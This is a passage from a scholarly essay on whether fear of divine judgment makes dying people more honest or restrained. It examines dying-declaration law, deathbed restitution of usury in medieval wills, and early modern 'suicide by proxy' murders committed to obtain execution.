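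The game with a die and two cups would need far fewer people, because every player makes 30 choices. Researchers could recruit four groups, believers and unbelievers with good and poor prognoses, and check whether a poor prognosis is associated with more cheating among the unbelievers than among the believers. If the only variation came from the die, about 235 people in each group would give a four in five chance of detecting a difference of one coin out of 30. People also vary in how much they cheat, so the real number would be larger, but a few hospitals together might recruit enough patients. Players should be able to name a relative to receive their winnings, since a patient with weeks to live may have little use for a day's wage.

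## Do the dying tell the truth, and is fear of judgment the reason?

For centuries, English judges and their successors elsewhere have had to decide whether dying people can be trusted to tell the truth. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true, because the person who made it did not swear to it before the jury and nobody can cross-examine her. A dying declaration is an exception. If a murder victim who knows she is dying names her killer, a witness can repeat her words in court after her death.

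The classic explanation comes from *R v Woodcock* (1789). Silvia Woodcock, who had been severely beaten, told a magistrate two days before she died that her husband William was responsible. According to Donaldson and Frederickson, in *Dying to Testify?*, the magistrate had no authority to put her on oath, so her statement was not an ordinary deposition. Chief Baron Eyre held that it could still be evidence if she had believed she was dying. He reasoned that in that state "every motive to falsehood is silenced", and that the situation creates an obligation equal to that of an oath. He added that such a woman would know she must soon answer to her Maker for the truth of what she said.

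Judges admitted dying people's statements as evidence long before they explained why. At a murder trial in 1722, a witness testified that he had warned the dying Edward Lutterell to tell the truth. Lutterell replied that he expected to be tried over the same events "at the bar in heaven", along with the men who had attacked him. One of the judges still gave more weight to a later statement Lutterell had made before two magistrates, because he thought Lutterell would have been in awe of the magistrates.

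The comparison with an oath also limited the exception. In 1784 a man named Drummond, charged with robbery, wanted to prove that someone else had confessed to it shortly before being hanged for a similar crime. The court refused to admit the confession because a condemned convict could not have testified on oath if he had lived. The ruling is hard to justify if the approach of death itself makes people truthful, because a man about to be hanged has little doubt that he will die.

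The speaker must also know that death is coming. In *Reg. v. Bedingfield* (1879), a woman whose throat had been cut spoke and then died within minutes. Chief Justice Cockburn would not treat her words as a dying declaration because nothing showed that she knew she was dying. The exception therefore depends on the speaker expecting to die, and any effect of a final period on conduct would depend on the same expectation.

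### Who could be trusted to swear

A person who swore an oath traditionally called on God to punish him if he lied, so judges wanted to know whether he believed in a God who would do so. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke argued that governments should tolerate many kinds of religious dissenter but not atheists, because promises, covenants and oaths could have no hold on people who denied God. He doesn't mention punishment after death in that passage.

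The jurist Edward Coke had gone further earlier in the century. According to the opinion in *Atwood v. Welton*, a Connecticut case of 1828, he thought that no infidel could be a witness, and he counted Jews as infidels. English judges abandoned this view in *Omychund v Barker* (1744), when Lord Chancellor Hardwicke and three senior judges accepted the evidence of a Hindu who had sworn in the manner of his own religion. They were satisfied that he believed in a God who had created the world and who rewarded the good and punished the wicked.

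American courts later disagreed about when the punishment had to come. In 1848 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court read *Omychund* as requiring belief in "a future state of rewards and punishments", meaning a state after death. The majority in a Connecticut case, *Atwood v. Welton*, had imposed the same test. But a North Carolina opinion, *Shaw v. Moore* (1856), points out that the report of *Omychund* doesn't show whether the Hindu witness expected his rewards and punishments in this world or the next. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Atwood v. Welton*, Justice John Thompson Peters dissented in *Atwood* because he thought belief in rewards and punishments in either world should be enough.

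Peters seems to have been right about healthy witnesses, since God or a court could still punish their perjury during their lives. Only a speaker close to death needs a belief in judgment after death to deter him from lying. The Ohio opinion in *Brock v. Milligan* (1840) describes an older view in which judges gave no weight to human penalties as a control on witnesses. That view was far too pessimistic about people with years to live, but human penalties can hardly deter someone with an hour left.

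The test also relied on people to be honest about their beliefs. John Stuart Mill complained in *On Liberty* (1859) that it let in every atheist who was willing to lie and kept out those brave enough to admit what they thought.

### No reason to lie, and no reason to be honest

*Lies on the Lips*, by Liang and Liang, quotes at length the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who gave two reasons for trusting the dying. One is that a dying person has no worldly purpose left for a lie to serve. The other is that if he believes a higher power will soon punish wrongdoers, his fear will outweigh any motive to deceive, including revenge. Shakespeare's Count Melun, mortally wounded in *King John*, gives both reasons. He asks why he should deceive anyone when he "must lose the use of all deceit", and he expects his life in the next world to depend on truth.

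Judges often combined two reasons for trusting the dying, fear of divine judgment and the lack of a motive to lie, though some relied mainly on one. The New York Supreme Court's *People v. Perry* (1870) rests on fear of judgment, since the speaker expects God to call him to "an immediate account" for everything he has done wrong. In an English property dispute of 1761, Lord Mansfield accepted a man named Medlicott's deathbed confession to forging a will, partly because Medlicott could have had no temptation to confess except to do justice and ease his conscience.

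The first reason conflicts with the argument about final periods. A dying man has little use for money or favours, so he gains little by lying, but he also risks little, because nobody will be able to prosecute him for perjury or refuse to deal with him again. In terms of the restraint condition, the judges had noticed that *g*, the gain from a wrong, shrinks as death approaches. Under the final-period argument, the earthly penalty shrinks too. Whether a selfish person becomes more honest depends on which shrinks faster, and if both reach zero, he has no worldly reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

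The judges were probably right about lies that would benefit the speaker personally. A man who falsely claims on his deathbed that he is owed money will not live to spend it. But some aims don't depend on being alive, such as ruining an enemy, protecting a son who fired the shot, or leaving a better reputation. These are also the aims most likely to make a victim lie about how he was killed.

Suppose a man hates a rival and values the rival's conviction at 2. In good health, he thinks a false accusation carries a one-in-ten chance of a perjury sentence, which he would count as a loss of 50. The expected penalty is 5, so he keeps quiet. When he is dying, the expected penalty falls to zero and the lie becomes worthwhile, unless his conscience stops him. But if he believes there is a 3 per cent chance of judgment after death, with a penalty of 100 and no hope of pardon, the expected penalty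 is 3 and he again chooses not to lie. The argument that the dying tell the truth therefore depends heavily on the fear of judgment in the cases that should worry a court most.

Remission is a smaller problem here than for the dying cheat who had two weeks to repent, because a lie told with someone's last breath leaves no time for repentance. Jarreau's *Dying declarations in an ever-changing world* quotes an American statement of the rule that requires the speaker to expect death "without opportunity for repentance". On that view *r*, the chance of remission, is close to zero, and the threatened penalty remains at full size.

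Courts do not always require death to be only moments away. *Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence* (Lau, 2018) describes a product liability case in which a man dying of asbestos-related disease signed an affidavit two days before his death. A federal court thought the affidavit was probably admissible. A believer in his position could lie and still have time to repent, but sincere repentance would presumably mean withdrawing the lie, which would defeat its purpose.

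### Must the speaker believe in judgment?

If fear of judgment makes a dying declaration reliable, a court ought to ask whether the speaker believed in judgment. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Aboriginal Dying Declarations* collects cases in which judges tried to answer this question or refused to ask it. In *R v Osman*, an English case of 1881, Justice Lush explained the exception for dying declarations by saying that nobody goes into the presence of his Maker "with a lie on his lips". Judges in Australia and Papua New Guinea later had to decide how to treat declarations by people who might not have shared that belief.

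In *R v Wadderwarri*, Justice Kriewaldt of the Northern Territory excluded an Aboriginal man's dying words. He told the jury that the hearsay exception for such statements depended on a belief that God punishes people who lie as they are about to die, and that Aboriginal people had no such belief. He heard no evidence about what the dead man believed, and many Aboriginal people were Christians. He said he was applying the same rule to Aboriginal and white people, though he thought a white man's statement would almost certainly have been admitted. The Commission calls such assumptions indefensible. It adds that in many Aboriginal communities words spoken by the dying have special significance, particularly if the right relatives are present.

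Justice Ollerenshaw followed this approach in *R v Madobi*, a case from Kiriwina in what is now Papua New Guinea. He understood that people there traditionally expected to go on existing after death on some uninhabited islands visible from the wharf, but he did not think they expected anyone to judge their sins. He admitted that he knew little about the subject. If he was right about their beliefs, his reasoning was better than that of judges who referred vaguely to a "hereafter", because an afterlife without judgment gives a dying person no reason to fear telling a lie.

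Later judges abandoned the inquiry. In *R v Kipali-Ikarum*, Justice Clarkson was not satisfied that the dead woman, who had attended Christian churches, had understood the faith. He admitted her statement anyway, because courts in England and Australia did not appear to examine a speaker's religious beliefs, even though many people in both countries had none. In *R v Peagui Ambimb*, Justice Raine refused to hear evidence about the speaker's religion. He saw no difference between a man who wants to make his peace with the world and a Christian who wants to make peace with God.

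Chief Justice Burbury of Tasmania went furthest, holding that a seriously ill hospital patient's statement was admissible even if she was an atheist, and that *Madobi* was wrong. The patient had no faith in the Bible and had refused to take an oath on it, but was willing to swear by God. The Commission recommended that the law state that traditional beliefs do not make an Aboriginal person's dying declaration inadmissible.

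This is plainly fairer, but it means fear of judgment no longer affects which statements a jury hears. Similarly, the committee that drafted the US federal rules of evidence conceded that the religious justification might no longer convince everyone and relied on "powerful psychological pressures" instead. Jarreau quotes a blunter explanation, that courts admit dying declarations because they badly need the evidence. A murder victim is often the only witness apart from the murderer, whatever the victim believed.

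### Revenge, confusion and leading questions

Critics have long doubted that dying declarations deserve special trust. Chowdhury, a judge in California, quotes an 1877 Wisconsin decision in which the court called them "a dangerous kind of evidence". The court's reasons were the speaker's weakness, his wish to justify himself and his readiness to blame others, along with leading questions and the lack of cross-examination. Fear of judgment could help with only some of these problems.

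Fear of judgment could deter deliberate lies. In 1781, judges considered the case of Margaret Tinckler, whom a woman had accused while dying after an illegal abortion. They all accepted the accusation as evidence, but disagreed about its weight because the dead woman had willingly taken part in the crime. Some thought it was enough to convict, since a woman who knew she was dying had no interest in excusing herself or unjustly blaming someone else, while others wanted further evidence to confirm it. A sincere believer might still persuade himself that a false accusation was just, if he was certain that a rival had ordered the attack on him and only guessed at who carried it out.

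Fear of judgment does not make a dying person's statement more accurate, however, and someone who is trying to tell the truth can still name the wrong attacker. An English edition of Pothier's treatise on obligations, which Donaldson and Frederickson quote, warns that the same situation which strengthens a person's sense of obligation may blur his memory and perception. The legal scholar Bryan Liang makes a medical version of this objection. Most American homicide victims die of penetrating wounds, and heavy bleeding deprives the brain of oxygen, which impairs thinking and may contribute to delirium.

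Leading questions can make a dying person's statement less reliable, as a Michigan murder case shows. The victim could move his lips but could not make a sound. He nodded when asked whether he had mouthed "Bald Head", then nodded again when asked whether he had mouthed "Raw Head". Raw Head was the defendant's nickname, and a second victim, who survived, also identified the defendant, so the second nod may well have been accurate. But the two nods alone show mainly that the victim was willing to agree with whoever was questioning him.

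The witness who repeats a dying person's words in court may also have misheard them or made them up. Liang and Liang argue that courts wrongly extend their trust in the dying person to this witness, who can expect to go on living and faces none of the pressures that supposedly make the dying honest.

They also object that an unbeliever who wants to harm an enemy doesn't fear divine punishment. In the restraint condition, *p* is zero for him, so the expected penalty after death is zero too. A court therefore can't give fear of God as the reason for trusting dying unbelievers, though they may still be honest from habit or because they care about the person they would be accusing.

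### What research on last words can show

Lau's article in the *American Criminal Law Review* is the most thorough attempt to test the rule against scientific evidence. He found no study that tests it directly, since researchers can't ethically bring people close to death to see whether they lie. He instead combined laboratory research on lying with studies of suicide notes and of prisoners' last statements before execution.

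Laboratory research suggests that lying takes effort because a liar has to hold back the truth, invent something else and keep the story consistent. Lau infers that someone bleeding from a gunshot wound will find lying harder than someone who has days to prepare a statement. That is plausible, but it would apply equally to a devout Catholic and an atheist.

Some of the same research also gives reason to doubt what dying people say. When people have a motive to lie, lying tends to be their first response, and they need time and effort to be honest. Lau cites studies linking lack of sleep and depleted self-control to dishonest behaviour. A badly wounded man with a grudge may therefore be more inclined to lie, and although he may be less able to tell a complicated lie, he needs only a simple one to accuse an enemy.

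Studies of last words suggest that most people facing death do not use their final messages to attack others. Fewer than 15 per cent of notes left by 138 people who died by suicide between 1955 and 1968 blamed somebody else. About 20 per cent of 172 later notes from Exeter in England did so, directly or indirectly. Among 251 last statements by prisoners executed in Texas, 13 blamed someone or something else and about 12 per cent expressed anger. Expressions of love and good wishes were much more common. Lau concludes that people near death are generally more interested in reconciliation than in ruining their enemies.

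This is some evidence against the idea that dying people are vengeful, but it doesn't show that they tell the truth, because a kind statement can be false. In the Exeter notes, 68 writers absolved other people of responsibility, and the figures don't show whether those people deserved it. The notes are also unrepresentative, since only 18 per cent of the people who died by suicide in a Kentucky study left one.

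Many of the accusations that reach court could be false even if few dying people make false accusations. Suppose that, of 1,000 dying people, 50 accuse somebody and 20 of those accusations are false. Then only 2 per cent of the dying have made a false accusation, but a jury that hears one of the 50 accusations has a 40 per cent chance of hearing a false one. Lau suggests that the rare statements that assign blame may be reliable, but the studies of last words do not report how often such statements are true.

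The last statements of executed prisoners are the closest thing to a test of honesty at the end of life. The prisoners know when they will die, and the law cannot punish them more heavily. In one study of 305 last statements, 22.6 per cent of the prisoners admitted guilt and 16.4 per cent claimed to be innocent. If approaching death reliably made people truthful, about 50 of the prisoners would have been innocent. It is hard to believe that all of them were telling the truth, though some may have been innocent, and others may have convinced themselves that they were or wanted to spare their families.

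Prisoners often mention God, prayer or the afterlife in these statements, and Lau thinks there may be "a kernel of truth" in the old religious explanation. But he reports no figures comparing the honesty of prisoners who mention God with that of prisoners who don't. A religious reference is also a poor sign of fear, because a prisoner who talks about heaven may be confident of going there. Even a confession that results from belief in judgment may be motivated more by hope of pardon than by fear. A guilty man who thinks God forgives only those who admit their crimes has a reason to confess, whether or not the threat of hell ever restrained him.

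Prisoners were more likely to express remorse when the victim's family attended the execution, which suggests that living people matter too. An all-knowing God would hear an apology whoever was in the room, so the difference seems more likely to come from facing the family than from fear of judgment. But relatives choose whether to attend, so it may have other causes.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of fearing judgment, and Lau himself says it is impossible to evaluate whether thoughts of the afterlife explain what he found. To test this, researchers would need dying declarations they could check against independent evidence, such as camera footage, and a record of each speaker's beliefs. If 5 per cent of unbelievers' accusations and 2 per cent of believers' were false, they would need about 600 declarations from each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference.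 Lau found only six federal trial judges who mentioned admitting a dying declaration in 2014 and 2015. State courts try far more murders, but if judges follow Burbury and do not ask whether the victim expected to be judged after death, the records will rarely show it.

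## Did fear of judgment make the dying repay what they had taken?

The medieval Catholic Church condemned lending at interest as usury, a kind of theft, and taught that God would not forgive a lender who kept the proceeds. Many lenders therefore ordered repayment in their wills, which name the sums and often the recipients. Historians can use these wills to learn whether people who expected judgment gave up money, but not whether that expectation had ever stopped anyone from lending at interest.

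### Restitution and purgatory

Any interest on a loan counted as usury, however low the rate. According to Nelson's *The Usurer and the Merchant Prince* (1947), this included profit that the lender only secretly hoped for, but an investor could properly profit from a partnership in which he shared the risk. Giving the interest back earned a lender no merit. Nelson quotes the theologian Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, who held that such a man only pays a debt.

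A dying usurer therefore had to make restitution, or seriously undertake to, before a priest could absolve him and save him from hell. He might still face purgatory, which he could shorten by giving alms and paying for masses. In the restraint condition, restitution raises *r*, the chance of remission, while alms and masses reduce *T*, the weight of purgatory.

*Sentio me grauatum de malo ablato* (Živković 2015) retells a story about the difference between returning money and giving alms. It comes from a sixteenth-century life of Osanna, a holy woman of Kotor, an Adriatic port in present-day Montenegro. The merchant Ieronimo Bisanti made a good confession, left money to the poor and died, but Osanna saw him in a vision suffering the harshest punishment in purgatory. He explained that he had bought cheap and sold dear, so his bequests had only returned other people's money and could not help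 him as real alms would have. He asked that his widow give the poor a quarter of her dowry and pay for masses, and after that he went to heaven.

A lender who knew whom he had overcharged was supposed to repay them or their heirs. If he didn't know, he left the money to the poor or to a church, as restitution of "uncertain" gains. The Church also put pressure on families. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied Christian burial to manifest usurers, meaning those whose lending was public knowledge. In 1274 the Second Council of Lyon declared their wills invalid unless they had repaid or guaranteed repayment.

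### What people gave back

The best figures come from Kotor. Živković found that 20 of the 74 wills that survive from 1326 to 1337 (27 per cent) left money for *male ablata*, things wrongly taken. Some people added "if I had any". The phrase *male ablata* usually meant usury but also covered embezzlement, extortion and gambling winnings. The sums ran from 2 perpers, left by a priest, to 400, which Johannes Glauacti left to widows, orphans and the poor.

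These wills don't include the value of the whole estate, so we can only guess how much of their gains people returned. One man thought 100 perpers would be enough to marry off two orphan girls. Two big merchants left 200 each. At 15 per cent a year, the upper end of the normal rate, a loan of 67 perpers outstanding for twenty years would earn 200 in simple interest. A big merchant could easily have lent more than that, in which case he returned only part of his interest.

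Rapetti writes in *Violated Balances and Reconstructed Salvation* that restitutions in thirteenth-century Venice were often substantial, and that artisans, public officials and women made them as well as merchants. She argues that they also reconciled people with their neighbours by turning illicit profits into something useful to the community.

The two wills of Manuele Zaccaria, a Genoese merchant, show how hard it is to establish why someone gave, though the title of a 1992 study of merchants in Genoa, *Buying a passport to heaven*, suggests a simple motive. Bezzina (2019), in *The two wills of Manuele Zaccaria*, reports that he left 300 lire to pious causes in 1271, when he was probably in his mid-thirties, and 2,000 lire in 1294. Aristocrats normally left no more than 100 to 150 lire. His first gift was less than a third of his eldest daughter's dowry, and his second was as much as two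 of his daughters would receive together.

Fear of judgment could explain why Zaccaria gave more as he aged, and Bezzina thinks he may have been repenting of unlawful profits. But the will of 1294 never mentions ill-gotten gains. He had also grown much richer, partly from alum mines in the eastern Mediterranean, and large gifts to the poor brought a family prestige. The earlier will also had a different purpose. Zaccaria had just betrothed his daughter to the son of one of Genoa's rulers and wanted to keep his new in-laws from inheriting his estate.

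In Dubrovnik, along the coast from Kotor, 21 per cent of wills made during the Black Death of 1348–49 left money for ill-gotten gains, up from 6.5 per cent in earlier periods. Živković takes these figures from the historian Gordan Ravančić, who concludes that the plague made people think about their wrongdoing. This looks like the effect of expecting to die soon, but the plague also killed heirs. Duval (2017), in *La société pisane vue à travers les testaments*, found that a narrow majority of the people whose wills she studied from fourteenth-century Pisa had no children. Someone with nobody to provide for gives up less by returning his profits. (Duval also finds a more individual fear of sin in these wills, so both may have mattered.)

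### Why a late pardon can encourage usury

A dying man can't spend his money, so repaying it costs him only what he would have left his heirs. Suppose a merchant can collect 1,000 lire in interest over his career. Using this money during his life is worth 600 lire to him, and leaving it to his children is worth another 500. Allowing for his doubts, he fears hell as much as losing 1,500 lire. He thinks he has a four in five chance of dying slowly enough to repent and repay, and he expects to go to hell if he dies suddenly.

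| Rule | Expected benefit of lending | Expected penalty | Does he lend? | If he has lent, does he repay when dying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pardon | 1,100 | 1,500 | No | No |
| Pardon if he repays everything | 700 | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Pardon if he repays half | 900 | 300 | Yes | Half |
| Pardon if he repays everything, then purgatory with a weight of 600 | 700 | 780 | No | Yes |

If the Church offers no pardon, a young merchant never lends at interest, but a man who has already done so has no reason to give anything back. If it pardons everyone who repays, a dying usurer gives up 500 to avoid a penalty of 1,500. The young merchant can now plan to do the same, like the people who put off baptism, so he lends. The offer of pardon therefore increases both usury and repayment, and a historian who counted only the repayments in wills would think that fear of judgment was making people more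 honest.

The prospect of purgatory stops the lender from making loans but still leaves him a reason to repay what he has taken when he dies. If masses and alms reduced the weight he gives purgatory from 600 to below 500, he would lend again.

Harvard University's *Restitution for Salvation* describes a document from early fourteenth-century Padua which suggests that a usurer could save his soul by returning only part of his gains, if the bishop approved. His confessor would set the terms. Accepting partial repayment was partly practical, because few bankers could work out exactly how much of their wealth came from usury. But a lender who expected such leniency had less reason to stop practising usury.

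We can't tell from wills how many merchants reasoned like this, but there is some evidence that the ban influenced how they did business while alive. The historian Raymond de Roover argued that bankers tried to comply with it, and Koyama's *Evading the ‘Taint of Usury’* describes how they replaced open loans with complicated contracts. In one, the borrower repaid in another city and another currency, at an exchange rate that favoured the lender. Lenders also had a worldly reason to do this, since a borrower could refuse to pay interest that no court would enforce.

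### The heirs' money

Heirs had to carry out most of these promises, and they had much less reason to do so than the people who had made them. A son of thirty who hands over his inheritance loses the use of it for decades, while his father's soul gets the benefit. He might still do it out of love for his father, or out of fear for his own soul if he kept stolen money. Francesco de' Medici, from a minor branch of the Florentine family, recorded repaying everyone who had borrowed at interest from him or his father. But the list fills only two pages of a thick account book, and according to Harvard University, repaying clients would not have ruined a family that lived mostly by trade. The children of a full-time banker might have been left with nothing. That may be why orders for restitution were far from universal in bankers' wills in the thirteenth century and became rarer by the middle of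 the fourteenth.

Executors did not always pay either. Duval (2013), in *L'argent des pauvres*, describes an official of the archbishop's court in Pisa who had to distribute pious bequests when the original executors had not. He also gave out money from usury restitutions, and three registers of his accounts survive from 1359 to 1424. The Church probably would not have needed such an official if families had reliably paid.

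Some people tried to satisfy both God and their relatives. Nycolaus Glauacti of Kotor set aside 200 perpers to make up for his ill-gotten gains, but he left the money to his wife, as long as she did not give up her place in his house within a year of his death. Otherwise his executors were to give it away as they thought best. Zaccaria arranged for much of his fortune to go to the poor if his male line died out, but he kept the family's towered houses for male relatives.

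### Priests, burial and tax on sin

Confessors certainly encouraged restitution. Of the 20 Kotor wills that include it, 16 mention a confessor, who was often also an executor. Many people also left a gift to the confessor or his church. But Živković doesn't say how many of the other 54 wills mention a confessor, so we can't tell whether his presence made restitution more likely. The four restitution wills that don't mention one include those with the three largest sums she quotes, left by Johannes and Nycolaus Glauacti and the other merchant who left 200 perpers. A confessor may have been present without being named, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that priests extracted the biggest payments.

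Kotor's law gave married men another motive for declaring restitution. A married man could leave no more than a quarter of his property for the good of his soul, unless he swore that he had acquired more than that dishonestly. A pious husband who wanted to give away a third therefore had a reason to confess to dishonest gains he had never made, which would leave his family with less. Dubrovnik's statutes had no such clause, which might partly explain why restitution was so much less common there before the plague.

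Fear of losing Christian burial could explain why notorious usurers repaid. An unburied corpse would have humiliated the family immediately, whatever they thought about hell. But this penalty was for manifest usurers, and the Kotor bequests were all for uncertain gains. A man who left money for sins he was not sure he had committed, against people he could not name, was in little danger of exclusion from the churchyard. His reputation needed little repair either, since nobody had accused him of the wrongs he was describing to the judge and the notary. Fear of God's judgment therefore explains these bequests better than fear of the Church's penalties.

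Koyama offers an economic explanation for the ban on usury, in which it benefited both the Church and the ablest merchants. Only merchants with enough education could write contracts that hid interest, so the ban protected them from competition. In his model, merchants have low, medium or high ability. Suppose a high-ability merchant would earn 12 if only others like him could lend, but a third of that, or 4, if everyone could. He does better under a strict law as long as evading it costs him less than 8, including his training and the risk of punishment. Koyama argues that the Church then recovered some of these profits through restitution and donations.

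There is some support for the first half of this argument. When the Medici returned to power in Florence in 1434, they soon reversed their rivals' ban on a type of currency exchange that had made the Medici rich, but did not legalise interest, though as the pope's bankers they might not have dared. The second half has less support. Koyama assumes that the Church's income rises with the amount of usury, and gives no figures for what it received. The Church gained nothing from restitution to known victims. Even where it profited, it could collect from a dying merchant only if he cared about his soul or his burial, so Koyama's account may explain why priests cultivated the fear of judgment, but it doesn't replace that fear as an explanation for repayment.

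### After purgatory

If fear of purgatory produced pious bequests, those bequests should have changed when people stopped believing in it. English Protestants rejected purgatory in the sixteenth century, and bequests for masses disappeared. But the 1547 law that stopped guilds from praying for the dead also dissolved the endowments that paid for such masses, so even people who still believed in purgatory could no longer safely leave money for them. Bequests to the poor continued. The historian W. K. Jordan thought that these and other secular gifts grew substantially, although critics objected that he had not adjusted for inflation.

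Restitution was mainly meant to make absolution possible, so it did not depend on belief in purgatory, and some Protestants still practised it. The preacher Hugh Latimer told Edward VI's court in 1550 that over three years his sermons on the subject had brought in more than £500, which he had passed on to the king's council. At least one of the people who paid had admitted cheating the Crown. They could still have spent the money in their lifetimes, so it is stronger evidence of conscience or fear than a similar sum left in a will would be.

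Michel Vovelle found that the share of wills in Provence requesting masses fell over the eighteenth century from roughly four in five to about half, although purgatory remained official doctrine. He took this as a sign that Provence was becoming less Christian. Philippe Ariès, another historian of death, thought instead that people had come to trust their families to do what was needed. If he was right, children may have gone on requesting many of the same masses without written instructions.

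## When has belief in judgment made the end of life more dangerous?

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, belief in judgment led some people in central and northern Europe to kill. They wanted to die but believed that God would damn them for suicide, so they committed a crime that carried the death penalty, usually the murder of a child. They expected to repent before their execution and go to heaven. Similar rules of pardon had led dying usurers to repay interest, which benefited the people they had overcharged or the poor. The historian Kathy Stuart calls the killings suicide by proxy. In *Suicide by Proxy in Early Modern Germany* (2023), she argues that they were an unintended result of governments' campaigns to discipline their subjects, and that the same governments struggled to stop them.

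### Three beliefs that led to murder

In 1704 Agnes Schicken, a 30-year-old servant in a Protestant part of Germany, killed a seven-year-old boy she had met that day. *Murder, Suicide and the Macabre*, a UC Davis podcast episode in which Stuart discusses her research, recounts that Schicken turned herself in immediately. She said the child was now saved and that she had killed him only so she could leave this world too. According to the Central European History Society's *2007-2008 Hans Rosenberg Article Prize Laudatio*, she told the authorities that "one should now do to her what she had earned".

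Her reasoning depended on three beliefs. The first was that suicide is unforgivable, because the sinner dies in the act and has no time to repent. Stuart finds that people gave this as their reason for not killing themselves.

The second was that God forgives a murderer who repents. Someone awaiting execution had an unusually good opportunity to repent, since clergy spent about three days preparing her. She confessed, received absolution and took communion. In the terms used earlier, the chance of remission, *r*, was zero for suicide and close to one for murder.

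The third was that a young child is innocent and goes straight to heaven. A killer who believed this could tell herself that she had done her victim no lasting harm.

The restraint condition can be extended to show how these beliefs worked together. Let *W* be the weight of the suffering a person expects if she goes on living, and *H* the weight she gives to the harm she would do her victim. As before, *p* is her credence in judgment and *L* is the penalty. She prefers living to suicide, but prefers murder followed by execution to either, when

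$$H + p(1-r)L < W < pL$$

This leaves out the pain of the execution and assumes that she expects to die forgiven if she lives out her natural life. Suppose *pL* is 100 and *W* is 40. She will not kill herself, because she fears damnation more than living. If she is 90 per cent sure of pardon after a murder, the expected penalty for it is 10, and she would kill unless *H* were above 30. Believing that the child is saved could bring *H* below that. If she is only 50 per cent sure of pardon, the expected penalty is 50, and she would not kill even if she cared nothing for the child.

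Fear of hell therefore kept these people from suicide, as preachers wanted. Combined with confidence in pardon, it also led some of them to kill someone else.

The belief about children was not always necessary. The historian Pieter Spierenburg, reviewing Tyge Krogh's *A Lutheran Plague*, notes that soldiers who killed in order to be executed usually chose another soldier or a male civilian. They could not assume that a grown man was free of sin. Many of them were trying to escape a severe corporal punishment, which suggests that a large enough *W* could outweigh concern for the victim even without a religious reason to think he would be saved.

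### Hamburg, Vienna and Copenhagen

According to Watt (2024), in *Kathy Stuart. Suicide by Proxy in Early Modern Germany*, Stuart found about four hundred cases of suicide by proxy, mostly from the later seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. Lutheran Hamburg and Catholic Vienna each had close to a hundred, and Hamburg's included about 82 child murders. Most of the perpetrators were women, and they typically gave themselves up. None confessed under torture, which makes their confessions more credible than confessions to witchcraft.

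Krogh, who works at the Danish National Archives, found 83 such murders in Copenhagen between 1697 and 1789. Krogh (2020), in *Commentary on an article by Tine Reeh and Ralf Hemmingsen*, adds 46 attempted murders and 15 cases in which someone invented a murder in the hope of being executed. ScienceNordic's *Danes killed to get killed* gives his estimates of how common the killings were in the eighteenth century. Copenhagen had about 1.5 a year for every 100,000 people, Stockholm 0.6 to 0.8, Nuremberg 0.6 and Hamburg 0.4 to 0.5. (Denmark's rate for homicides of every kind is now about 1.)

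Krogh thinks Lutheran teaching made the crime especially attractive, because it promised heaven to any sinner who sincerely repented. A Catholic could expect purgatory first, and a Calvinist had little reason to think God had chosen a murderer for salvation. But Catholic Vienna had as many cases as Lutheran Hamburg. This isn't very surprising, because a Catholic still had a strong reason to prefer purgatory to hell. Spierenburg also points out that historians of France and other non-Lutheran countries have not searched for these murders systematically.

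Calvinist Geneva fits Krogh's account better than Stuart's. Watt sees it as a problem for Stuart because Geneva's morality court disciplined people as intrusively as any government in Europe, yet no surviving record describes anyone there committing a crime in order to be executed. The city did have a great many direct suicides in the late eighteenth century. Predestination could explain the difference, because under that doctrine repenting on the scaffold would not change whether a person was saved. But Geneva is only one city, and its people may also have stopped believing that suicide led to hell.

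### What the killers said in court

Establishing that someone committed a murder is much easier than establishing that she did it to be executed. Bergman (2024), in *Longing for the scaffold*, gives several reasons. Courts asked leading questions, and in a Swedish case from 1845 the draft and final records of the accused woman's statement differ, in places substantially. Motives were also mixed. A person who had killed in anger might start to speak of longing for heaven once her execution was near.

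Reeh and Hemmingsen (2018), in *Common Sense, No Magic*, reread the court records of 21 people on Krogh's Copenhagen list, all but one of them women. They thought that probably only four, all serving long sentences, had wanted to die. None of the 21 described execution as a way to salvation. One of the four, Dorthe Pedersdatter, killed a child in the women's prison in 1758 and told the prison master that she could not bear her long imprisonment. Reeh and Hemmingsen attribute most of the other killings to mental disorder or acute distress.

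Krogh replies that judges had no reason to ask about religion, because before 1767 a wish to be executed did not affect whether a murderer was executed. Defence lawyers concentrated on insanity, the only plea that could save their clients. He relies on other evidence, including street ballads in which the Devil tempts the murderer, God brings her to repentance, and she goes happily to her death.

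The two sides disagree most sharply about Margrethe Christensdatter, who killed a nine-year-old girl in 1741. When lawyers asked whether she had done it in order to die, she answered "no, definitely not" and said the idea had come to her in a dream. Krogh points out that admitting such a motive could have brought a harsher execution and burial outside the churchyard. He also cites the memoirs of a pastor, Henrik Gerner, whom she had visited several times because she was anxious about her salvation. Shortly before the murder, Gerner had told her to stop coming.

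Krogh is right that a court record's failure to mention religion is weak evidence that religion played no part. But the ballads are also weak evidence of what any particular killer wanted, since their writers told much the same story about every killer. They are better evidence of what people in the crowd had heard about execution. Gerner's memoirs, which appeared thirty years after Christensdatter's death, show that she worried about her soul, but not that she killed to save it.

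The choice of cases also affects the results. Krogh counted a murder if it met any one of several criteria, such as the killer having no reason to harm the victim, so the count will include some people who were delusional and not seeking execution. Reeh and Hemmingsen picked cases in which Krogh's summaries mentioned social or mental problems, so finding many such problems was to be expected. A severely depressed woman may also have feared hell. Sara Stähelin, whom Berger studies in *Bodies in Pain*, wanted relief from prolonged pain and comfort from a community that had turned away from her, but above all she wanted to save her soul.

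Some people certainly reasoned as Schicken did, but we don't know what share of the four hundred they were. Some might have sought execution without any religious belief. Jens Nielsen, the last person Denmark executed for a crime in peacetime, said openly in 1892 that he wanted to die and gave no religious motive.

### When governments changed the penalty

The best evidence that people were responding to the penalties comes from Vienna. Many suicidal people there damaged a crucifix or a consecrated host, which was also a capital crime. In six months of 1712 the city beheaded six women and one man for this. Shortly afterwards the authorities began to imprison such offenders instead, and suicidal people turned to murdering children. Elsewhere, people who wanted to die had confessed to witchcraft, bestiality or infanticide, whether or not they were guilty, but by the early eighteenth century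 these confessions were less likely to lead to execution. The milder penalties were humane in themselves, but they left murder as the most reliable way to be executed.

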